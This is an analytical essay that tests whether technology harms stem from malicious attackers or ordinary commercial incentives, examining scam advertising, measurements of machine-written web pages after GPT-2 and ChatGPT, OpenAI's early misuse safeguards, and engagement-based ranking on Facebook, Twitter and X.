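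Under a 95% threshold, 100 advertisements that the system correctly rates as 90% likely to be fraudulent would all run. Blocking them would stop 90 frauds and turn away ten honest advertisers. The high threshold protects honest businesses from mistakes, but it also lets the platform keep the fraudsters' money, while the victims' losses do not appear in its accounts. Rhode Island sued Meta over fraudulent advertisements in October 2026. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of both profiting from the advertisements and helping to create them, which, if proved, would go beyond failing to check its customers.

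The joint view lets a planner look for the link in the chain that is easiest to break. Police may have to find thousands of fraudsters in many countries, whereas a platform can change a single threshold. The fraudsters might then move to another platform, so the benefit depends on how good their alternatives are. The same reasoning applies to much worse attacks. Amodei fears that competitors will drop costly filters against biological weapons, a commercial decision that could help a terrorist carry out an attack.

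The view becomes useless if every business an attacker relied on counts as a culprit, since that would include a fraudster's electricity and telephone companies. It is reasonable to hold a firm partly responsible when it could have made the abuse much harder at a tolerable cost but chose not to because it would have lost income. Makers of nudify apps and companies that sell advertising to scammers are more likely to meet that test than a power company. Even then, the firm's share of the blame is a matter of judgement, because the harm required both the firm and the attacker.

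### Stating in advance what incentives should cause

None of these works adds up the harm done by attackers and by ordinary business, and the available records may overrepresent attackers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that AI companies' occasional risk disclosures focus "almost exclusively" on malicious use and ignore profit-driven uses that may do equal harm. It mentions Anthropic's reports of recruitment fraud, malware and networks of political bots. Companies have an incentive to report this way, because exposing a hacker makes them look vigilant, while publishing evidence against their own products invites lawsuits and lost sales. But the lack of disclosure does not show that the unreported harms are large.

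Explaining harms by incentives has its own weakness, because incentives can be made to explain almost any outcome after the event. If a social network fills with junk, the explanation is advertising income, and if the network removes the junk, it is fear of losing advertisers. Since incentives can explain both results, citing them doesn't predict which one will happen. A useful explanation has to specify beforehand who will earn money from which activity, and what should happen when the payment changes.

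If the invented web pages are made for advertising income, the publisher should stop when that income falls below 1 cent a page, even if the AI system works as well as ever. If the pages keep appearing at a loss, somebody probably has another reason to make them, and propaganda becomes a better explanation.

Simple calculations like these can also predict that something will not happen. Kokotajlo expected AI assistants to play video games with their users by 2026. He told Collier that he had overlooked how much it costs to process video with a model, and how little extra revenue a company would get from it. He said he should "have done more napkin math about the business side".

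The curl project, which makes a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws. In 2025, worthless reports written with AI began to overwhelm it. LWN, a news site about free software, describes several remedies tried by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. He asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He concluded that the problem was people rather than AI, and the project stopped paying rewards at the start of February 2026.

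Someone who blamed the rewards should have predicted less junk and fewer reports. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) did report that junk was no longer a problem. About 15% to 16% of reports identified genuine vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood. But the number of reports rose instead of falling. They were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and a later post, *ignore the slop*, put the rate at four to five times that of 2024. Nearly all the reports involved AI.

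The end of the rewards may not explain the decline in junk, because AI tools improved during the same months. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend. The poll did not separate projects that paid for reports from those that did not. If junk declined equally in both, better tools would be the likelier cause.

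A defender of the incentive explanation could reply that reporters now work for reputation, or to advertise their security software. That may well be true, but it isn't a successful prediction if it is offered only after the reports have doubled. A better test would be to end payments at a randomly chosen half of a group of similar projects that all pay rewards, then compare the number of junk reports between the two halves over the following months.

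## Machine-written text: the fear of propaganda and the growth of advertising pages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator that it held back for fear of misuse. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue almost any passage a user gave it. A good sample usually took a few tries, and the program sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Even so, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that technologies of this kind were "reducing the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns".

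The post listed four malicious uses, with spam and phishing last, and noted that some of the people already abusing social media had political aims. It did not mention advertising income. The closest it came to a commercial motive was a remark that GPT-2, after extra training on Amazon reviews, could write new ones to match a chosen star rating.

OpenAI then released the model in stages, to give people time to examine each version before the next came out. It first published a small version with 117 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. In May 2019 it published a version with 345 million and shared the two largest, with 762 million and 1.5 billion, with partners studying misuse and defences. OpenAI accepted that many others could already build something like the 345-million version, so the policy could slow imitators but not stop them.

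The company also looked for the attackers it feared. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that staff monitored forums where people discuss misinformation, malware and fraud. After GPT-2 came out, they saw plenty of talk about misuse, but few experiments and no successful deployments. They also consulted threat analysts, who saw no discernible change in the operations of the most skilled and best-funded groups. The analysts thought language models might not be worth a large investment yet, because nobody had shown that the models wrote much better than existing methods or that users could control what the models wrote about.

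GPT-3 was a much stronger writer, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested it on propaganda. Their report, *Truth, Lies and Automation* (2021), used the Russian effort to interfere in an American presidential election as its model. That effort had needed hundreds of people. The researchers paired GPT-3 with human operators on six disinformation tasks. They concluded that it could help people produce messages of moderate to high quality on a much greater scale than before, according to Global Government Forum's *AI could scale up disinformation campaigns, researchers warn* (2021). They did not expect it to work alone, and Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes their judgement that no existing system could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency, the organisation behind the Russian campaign.

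In January 2023, researchers at CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory published the most detailed forecast, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), drawing on a workshop with 30 specialists. An influence operation is a covert, organised attempt to change what a population believes or does. The researchers expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists, make campaigns larger, and allow new tactics such as personal conversations with a chatbot. They also expected operations to become harder to find, because investigators often caught propagandists by spotting the same text on many accounts, and a language model can word every message differently.

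Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful to propagandists, but unsure exactly how. They also left open when easy-to-use tools would reach the public, although ChatGPT had come out two months before their report. Their forecast includes firms motivated by profit, propagandists-for-hire that might gain an advantage over rivals by automating their writing. Unlike a content farm's advertisers, these firms' clients pay for covert influence.

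CSET and Goldstein and colleagues chose to study propaganda, so their focus on propagandists does not mean they predicted that propagandists would do most of the harm. OpenAI's safeguards are better evidence of what people expected, because the company had to decide which abuses to look for first.

### Pill sellers among the customers

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. It designed its rules and monitoring mainly around risks identified in earlier research, such as misleading political content and malware. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), whose first author was Miles Brundage, reviewed what had happened since.

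Staff had stopped "hundreds of actors" who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Staff had not foreseen some of these uses, and had foreseen others but not how common they would be. The post gives two examples of abuse that had featured less in the early risk assessments than influence operations: spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

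One of OpenAI's safeguards was designed for the wrong kind of abuse. The company limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time because past influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles. A pilot study of longer outputs found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the company's rules. Its staff came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater danger. Medical spammers also have little need for long articles.

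The review doesn't count each type of abuse, so we can't know what share of the hundreds were spammers. It also covers only people whom OpenAI caught misusing its service, and a competent intelligence agency should be harder to catch than someone advertising pills. Some of the spammers were also attackers rather than people following ordinary incentives, since anyone who knowingly sells worthless pills is committing fraud.

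The same post gives a clearer case of an ordinary incentive, as an example of how a user's interests can differ from society's. In March 2022, OpenAI observed that fully automated copywriting could benefit the people who publish the text but be "bad for the information ecosystem as a whole". ChatGPT made such copywriting available to the public almost nine months later.

### Counting machine-written pages

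The largest measurement so far is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web, using 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. The researchers sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a site. From each snapshot they took every site in the top tier, about 900, and a random sample from the other five tiers, then weighted the results to match the whole archive.

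They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 11.6% in the most-linked tier and 27.5% in the least-linked. The two lowest tiers produced 79% of the increase, only somewhat more than their 70% share of the pages. Besides any content farms, these tiers include a dog-walking service in Louisville, a French roofing contractor and a Swedish rabbit breeder.

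Any such estimate depends on software to detect AI-written text, which wrongly flags some human writing and misses some machine writing. Visokay and colleagues measured the wrong flags on pages from before 2022, when nearly every flag had to be a mistake. Their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages from those years. When they tested it on texts known to come from language models, it caught about 72.5% of the fully machine-written English ones.

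With those two rates, a simple calculation turns the share of flagged pages into an estimate of the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If the detector flags 250 of 1,000 English pages, the true share of machine-written pages is (0.25 − 0.045) ÷ (0.725 − 0.045), or about 30%. The detector caught 219 of these roughly 301 pages, missed the other 82 or 83, and wrongly flagged 31 written by people. On pages that mix English with another language, a 25% flag rate would be no evidence of machine writing, because the detector flagged 28.5% of such pages from before 2022.

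The full statistical model applies this reasoning separately to different kinds of page and adds a second detector, Binoculars, for pages with English text. Its margin of error is narrow, from 22.9% to 24.4%, but assumes the model is right. For example, the model uses a catch rate of just 36.3% for other languages, based on tests of text by older AI systems in only some of those languages.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages from July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues put the English-only share at 32.8% a month later. Pew used the same Pangram model but did not correct for its errors. That alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because Pew's detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages before ChatGPT and would have to miss more than 70% of machine-written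 pages for both totals to be right. Pew counted only pages that AI had written or "substantially edited", and a stricter standard for editing may account for part of the difference.

He, Ardi and colleagues (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, counted websites instead of pages, looking for sites whose informative text is mostly machine-written. If 5% of sites were mostly machine-written and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about one flagged site in six would be a mistake. To reduce such mistakes, they scored 15 pages from each site with Binoculars and trained a classifier on the pattern of scores. In tests on sites of known origin, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human-written sites and missed about 2% of the machine-written ones.

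Among 117,069 sites from Common Crawl, 7.3% were mostly machine-written. The share was 2.0% for sites that first appeared in the archive in late 2022, 25.0% for those from early 2025 and 20.9% for those from early 2026. The recent fall may not be real. He and colleagues made 67 new sites in September 2026 with the updated tools of the website builder Wix, and their method detected none of them, so they treat their figures as lower bounds. The Binoculars detector also did hardly better than chance on individual web pages in Visokay and colleagues' statistical model. Combining 15 carefully chosen pages should help, but how much it helps outside the test sites is uncertain.

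### Half of new articles, a quarter of all pages

The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies attract visitors. Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three AI detectors. Articles written mostly by AI made up 49.9% of those published in the first quarter of 2026, and the share had stayed close to half for five quarters.

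Graphite's figure is a share of new articles, whereas Visokay and colleagues measured everything in the archive, including pages that people wrote before language models existed. If a web of 1,000 human-written pages gains 200 new pages a year, half of them written by AI, then after two years AI has written 200 of the 1,400 pages, or 14%, even though its share of new pages is 50%. Graphite also counted only articles and lists, leaving out the shop listings, contact pages and forums that make up much of the web.

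So the total can keep rising while the share of new articles stays flat, but a flat share does not explain why the total has been rising faster. Perhaps publishers are adding pages more quickly, or the growth is in kinds of pages that Graphite left out.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English-language websites that the Internet Archive had recently saved for the first time, and found that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of them by mid-2025. Pew's share also rises to over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release.

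| Study | What it counted | Latest share | Corrected for both kinds of error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, AI-written or AI-edited | 24% (August 2026) | Yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, AI-written or substantially edited | 10% (July 2026) | No |
| He and colleagues | English sites first archived in that period, mostly AI-written | 20.9% (early 2026) | No, but few false alarms |
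| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English sites, AI-written or AI-assisted | 35% (mid-2025) | No |
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-written | 50% (early 2026) | No |

The studies report different levels of machine-written text, but all of them found a steep rise after ChatGPT's release. They are not fully independent, because all but the main count by He and colleagues relied at least partly on Pangram's software.

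### Following the money

These totals don't show who published the text or why. To look for signs of both, he and his colleagues recorded the advertisements, sales links and software on 10,070 of the mostly machine-written sites and on a random sample of other sites. They also had a language model sort each site into a category. In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of the machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 59.9% of the rest.

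Most of the web was commercial already, so the first figure means little without the second. Combined with the overall share of 7.3%, the two figures imply that about 9% of commercial sites were mostly machine-written, roughly two and a half times the share among other sites (4%). In a second sample, which He and colleagues took from Bing's answers to how-to questions, mostly machine-written sites were about as likely to be commercial as the rest.

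Many of the commercial sites belonged to plumbers, clinics and software companies that used AI to describe their own services. A plumber who does this has an ordinary incentive, but he earns his money from plumbing, and a dull page about blocked drains may harm nobody. Content farms, which exist to earn money from the pages, are only part of the total.

The way the machine-written sites make money suggests that some of them are content farms. They used Google's AdSense, which is open to small publishers, more often than other sites did (16.9% against 12.1%), and used more selective advertising networks less often. A publisher that relies on single visits from search engines has little reason to care whether readers come back, and only 3.1% of the machine-written sites asked readers for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites.

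The largest group with a shared owner was 18 sites that sent their advertising income to a single AdSense account. Each covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to an invented author with a machine-made portrait. Together they held more than 290,000 posts. A person writing one post every hour, eight hours a day, would have needed about a century to produce them.

Another 32 sites apparently earned their money from links, though a planner might have suspected propaganda because they carried no advertisements. They all linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to people who want to rank higher in search results. Their articles, on subjects such as jewellery and science, only had to look like articles.

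Some site owners bought or revived old web addresses. CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later carried generic posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. Such an address may keep the trust and incoming links that its former owner earned.

This evidence fits the incentive explanation but does not properly test it. Dolezal and colleagues also attribute the spread mainly to economic incentives rather than "coordinated intent", but they cite other researchers for this and did not measure motives themselves. A better test would follow what happens to these sites when an advertising network or search engine stops rewarding them. Graphite suspects this has already happened, and that publishers stopped expanding their use of AI because the articles did badly in search.

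### How much harm the pages do

A page does almost no harm if nobody reads it. Graphite ran a separate study and reports that articles written mostly by machine largely fail to appear in Google and ChatGPT. It suspects that these articles get less traffic than human writing, but has not measured this.

He and colleagues found otherwise on Bing. During 2025, they searched for the titles of 10,000 articles from wikiHow, a site of practical instructions. For 43.8% of the searches, at least one of the first ten results led to a mostly machine-written site. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, at a median position of 12 against 11. Both findings could be true, since they concern different search engines and Graphite counted articles instead of sites. But the Bing results show that not all search engines keep such pages away from readers.

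People also worry that the pages contain false information. In a survey by Dolezal and colleagues, about three-quarters of American adults agreed that they were encountering more incorrect information as AI content spread. To check, the researchers had a language model pick out up to five factual claims from each sampled page and paid people to look for evidence about them. They then compared each month's share of refuted claims with the amount of AI text that month. The two should have risen together if AI text were making the web less accurate, but the correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

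The check was too small to settle the question. Fifty people each examined five articles, so it covered at most 250 articles over 33 months, or about eight a month. Suppose 5% of the claims on human-written pages were false, and 10% of those on AI pages. Once AI pages made up 35% of the total, the overall error rate would have risen from 5% to 6.75%. With 38 claims a month, the number of false claims would have risen from 1.9 to 2.6 a month. A study of this size could easily miss that increase, even though the AI pages in the example have twice the error rate.

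The method also compared one month with another rather than AI pages with human ones, and it counted a claim as an error only if the checkers found evidence against it. An invented detail about an obscure product would probably be classed as "not enough evidence" rather than as an error. The result gives reason to doubt that falsehood has increased enormously, but it doesn't show that machine-written pages are as accurate as human ones.

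Dolezal and colleagues found that the average similarity in meaning among AI pages was 33% higher than among human-written pages, and that the AI pages were much more cheerful. This could make the web duller and narrower. Someone searching for medical advice might lose a few minutes to a bland, repetitive page, or might miss a better answer because of it. Nobody has totaled these losses in a way that would allow comparison with the harm from spam, let alone the harm from a successful propaganda campaign.

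### Propagandists use the tools too

Propagandists did adopt language models. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had stopped five covert influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models to write comments and articles and invent profiles for fake accounts. OpenAI saw no sign that the models had brought them a meaningfully larger audience. Machine-written text has also appeared in disinformation datasets, which Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) searched for it. He and colleagues cite evidence that its share of fact-checked disinformation is growing.

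*Generative Propaganda* (2025), an interview study by Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, suggests that early forecasts also misjudged how propagandists would use AI. Political content creators in India told the researchers that they mostly wanted to persuade people, and often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble or damage to their reputations. People who counter propaganda in Taiwan saw outright deception as part of a wider effort to make certain opinions look more common than they were. AI helped by saving labour, for example in translation, and by making campaigns harder to detect. Goldstein and colleagues had made similar predictions about cost and discovery.

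The web measurements can't show how large this activity is. Common Crawl does not reach pages behind a login and misses much of social media, and Visokay and colleagues excluded any page with fewer than 500 characters of text. The measurements would therefore miss almost all the activity of a network of fake accounts posting two-sentence comments, and OpenAI had concluded by 2022 that short posts might be the greater risk. The public record also includes only the operations that somebody detected. If language models have made the best campaigns harder to find, as Goldstein and colleagues expected, that record will make propaganda look smaller and clumsier than it is.

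### Scoring the forecast

This section scores the forecast behind OpenAI's early safeguards, which gave more prominence to propagandists than to sellers and spammers. OpenAI did not publish the forecast in full, so the second column below draws on the company's 2019 post and 2022 review.

| Part | Forecast | Record by late 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit | Mainly propagandists | Mostly businesses and website owners, with some propagandists | No |
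| Motive | Political influence | Mostly customers, advertising income and search rank | No |
| Act | Producing misleading text cheaply and in bulk | Producing text of all kinds cheaply and in bulk | Partly |
| Harm | A public misled by fake content | Repetitive pages in search results, and no clear change in accuracy | Not shown |
| Scale | No figure | About a quarter of web pages | Cannot score |
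| Date | None | Mostly after November 2022 | Cannot score |

The verdict is "wrong culprit" if the measure is the amount of machine-written text on the open web. Even if every mostly machine-written site without a clear financial incentive were secretly propaganda, they would make up only about a fifth of the total in the Common Crawl sample. Some propaganda sites may also carry advertisements, but only a great many of them would change the result. Clark reached much the same view in 2024, before any of these measurements existed.

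However, the scoring rule is based on harm, and one campaign that changed a close election might do more harm than a million forgettable pages about eggs. The verdict on harm is therefore provisional. It rests on the absence of any known AI-written campaign with such an effect, and successful campaigns would try to stay hidden. Good evidence that fake accounts had shifted opinion on social media would change the verdict to "mixed", or even to "right but late".

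## Recommender systems: foreign manipulation and ranking for engagement

People worried about fake accounts on social media long before language models could write their posts. After the American presidential election of 2016, investigators and journalists focused on a Russian propaganda organisation and a British consulting firm, two outsiders that had used the platforms to reach voters. Other critics blamed the platforms' own recommender systems, which choose the posts each user sees. The platform companies earn most of their money from advertising, so they gain when people keep looking at the screen.

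### How engagement ranking works

Early social networks showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Most now sort posts by how the user is likely to react to them.

The software begins by collecting candidates. Twitter's engineers said in 2023 that their system narrowed hundreds of millions of recent posts to about 1,500 for each user, roughly half of them from accounts the user did not follow. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates the probability of each possible reaction to each post. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying, reposting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up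 the results and sorts the posts by their totals. With three reactions, the sum is:

score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + (share weight × chance of a share)

Suppose a user could see two posts, one from the local library announcing longer opening hours and one from a neighbour accusing the council of robbing the town. A like has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 2. The probabilities are invented.

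| | Library post | Council post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a reply | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a share | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 1 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 5 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The library post ranks first when a reply has a weight of 1, but the angry post ranks first at any reply weight above 2. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting anger. An engineer might raise the weight to encourage conversation, but the formula counts furious and friendly replies equally.

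In the ranking weights that Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, partly to make up for replies being much rarer. Companies usually choose weights by experiment, giving different versions to different groups of users and keeping the one that brings more people back. In its analysis of a bill on children's accounts, the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarized the commercial reasoning as "more engagement means more ad sales means more profits".

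### The culprits people feared after 2016

The Internet Research Agency was a Russian organisation with close links to the Russian government. Its staff posed as Americans online and wrote their posts by hand. American investigators concluded that it wanted to help Donald Trump and deepen divisions among voters. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content over two years.

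That figure counts everyone who might have seen even one post. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examines who saw the posts and whether the posts had any effect. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users from April to October 2016 and used a record of how these users then voted. They also collected everything posted by the accounts these users followed, and picked out posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

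Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, and most of them probably favoured Trump already. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median user's feed contained no Russian posts.

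Eady and colleagues then compared each person's opinions before and near the end of the campaign. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions on eight issues, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their voting. They estimated that exposure reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

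The election was close enough that even a small effect deserves checking. Hillary Clinton needed to win Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. She lost Michigan by about 0.2 points and each of the others by a little over 0.7. About 21% of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, a 0.78-point switch among them would be about 0.16 points among all voters. Each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the margin would change by about 0.33 points. If the effect were spread evenly across the country, it would have changed the result in Michigan but not in the other two states.

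However, the study was observational, so people who followed accounts that shared Russian posts may have differed from others in ways the surveys did not measure. Eady and colleagues could not see which posts people read. They studied only Twitter and did not examine the theft and publication of Democratic emails. They suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked.

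Cambridge Analytica, the British firm, worked for Trump's campaign. In March 2018, newspapers reported that it had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. A few hundred thousand people had installed the quiz, and Facebook's rules at the time let it collect their friends' data too. The firm had advertised psychological profiles that would let a campaign tailor its messages to each voter's personality. Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, finished investigating in 2020 and reported that the firm had mostly used widely available methods and that some of its own staff had doubted their accuracy. Users' privacy was breached, but nobody has shown that the profiles changed many votes.

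### The commercial explanation

Some critics were already blaming the business model. In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, Eli Pariser warned that personalised ranking would isolate people within their own opinions. In 2013 Tristan Harris, then at Google, circulated a presentation in which he urged colleagues to stop competing for users' attention. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in a 2017 talk that companies were building systems of persuasion just to make people click on advertisements.

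The best-known evidence for their view came from Facebook. In January 2018 the company announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions" by giving more weight to comments and to exchanges between friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but value that time more. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. They showed that Facebook had also made the change because comments and other interactions had been falling and staff worried that people might eventually leave. After the change, the company's researchers warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage. European political parties had told Facebook that they were posting more negative messages because those now did better. The Journal reported that Zuckerberg resisted some proposed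 remedies because he feared they would reduce engagement. Facebook replied that any ranking method could promote objectionable posts.

The documents show that from 2017 an angry-face reaction counted five times as much as a like. In 2020 the company cut that weight to zero, and The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing material, while their activity did not fall. The company had apparently kept a harmful weight for three years without needing it. Its pursuit of engagement explains why staff tried the weight, but the delay in removing it looks more like inertia or an unjustified fear of losing users.

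Researchers outside Twitter could test its ranking without internal documents. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 users and collected the first ten posts that the ranking system would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order.

The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary) overall and 0.75 among political posts. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. The chronological list contained only accounts that the user had chosen, so the differences came from the ranking and not just from users following angry accounts.

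Participants also said whether they wanted to see similar posts. They rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated the ranked political posts 0.18 lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the system held their attention even though it chose political posts they valued less.

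Readers reported that the ranked posts made them happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to be happier and less angry, because companies want people to come back. Knowing that incentive was not enough to predict all the emotional effects.

Asking users what they want would not remove every problem either. When the researchers re-sorted each person's roughly 20 posts by that person's stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell, but almost entirely because posts from the other political side disappeared. A platform would have far more posts to choose from and might find some from political opponents that people would welcome.

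### What people see and what they believe

A feed with angrier posts does not necessarily make people angrier for long or change their opinions. To test whether it does, researchers have to alter people's feeds and survey them later.

Around the 2020 US election, Meta allowed Andrew Guess and other academics to move randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources, though less uncivil language on Facebook. Their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the ordinary feed in the comparison may have been milder than usual.

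The evidence for the popular theory that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extremist videos is also weaker than many critics expected. Milli and colleagues cite later studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other sites. In one of these, Annie Chen and colleagues found that the channels' audience was mostly a small group who already had high levels of racial and gender resentment. They collected their data in 2020, after YouTube had changed its recommendations to reduce borderline material, so the study doesn't show what the earlier system did.

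The order of posts in a feed can affect how people feel about their political opponents. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds on X (formerly Twitter). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and the extension moved these posts down for some people and up for others. After about a week, people who had these posts moved down felt warmer towards the other party by roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who had them moved up felt colder by about the same amount. The experiment doesn't show that X's usual ranking has this effect.

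In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users of X to stay on either its usual ranked feed or its chronological one, randomly assigned, for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching ranking on as well as off.

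Switching on the ranked feed changed some opinions. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also less favourable to Ukraine's president and gave more priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. An index of all the policy and news questions moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions followed a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not detectably change.

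Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect, which matches the result from Meta's platforms. Gauthier and colleagues have a plausible explanation. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, and a chronological feed still shows posts from the accounts people follow. An experiment that only turns ranking off could therefore miss an earlier effect. But people who chose the chronological feed may also have differed from other users from the start. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but could not rule out differences in personality.

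| Evidence | Effect on what people saw | Effect on what they believed |
|---|---|---|
| Eady and colleagues, Russian posts on Twitter | A few posts a day, mostly for strong Republicans | None detected |
| Milli and colleagues, ranking on Twitter | More anger and partisanship | Worse feelings about opponents just after reading; later effects not measured |
| Guess and colleagues, ranking off on Facebook and Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content | None detected |
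| Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts moved on X | More or less hostility, by design | About 2 points on a 100-point scale |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking on | More activists, fewer news organisations | More conservative views on some issues |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking off | Fewer activists, more news organisations | None detected |

It would be inconsistent to dismiss the Russian campaign because Eady and colleagues found no effect while ignoring the similar result from Meta's platforms. If anything, the Meta result is stronger evidence, because Guess and colleagues assigned the feeds at random.

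However, all the experiments would miss any effect that ranking has on both groups. If politicians write nastier posts because ranking rewards them, people with chronological feeds will see nastier posts too, so comparing the groups won't reveal the effect, even if it is large. The European parties' complaints to Facebook suggest that politicians do respond to ranking this way, but don't show how much this changes public opinion.

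Ranking for engagement may not be the only cause of the results from X. Ranked posts averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 for chronological ones, as would be expected if the platform ranked for engagement. But the ranked feed also promoted conservative posts, even to Democrats. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects could depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, Elon Musk. If Musk adjusted the ranking to spread his own politics, he would have been pursuing influence rather than advertising income. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company, which is a reason to doubt that he was the only cause. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two motives.

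### Harm to young users in court

American courts have dealt with a harm that the debate over foreign propaganda mostly passed over. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, as Common Dreams reported in *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The plaintiff, now a young woman, says she became addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. AP (2026) reported in July that Meta had appealed.

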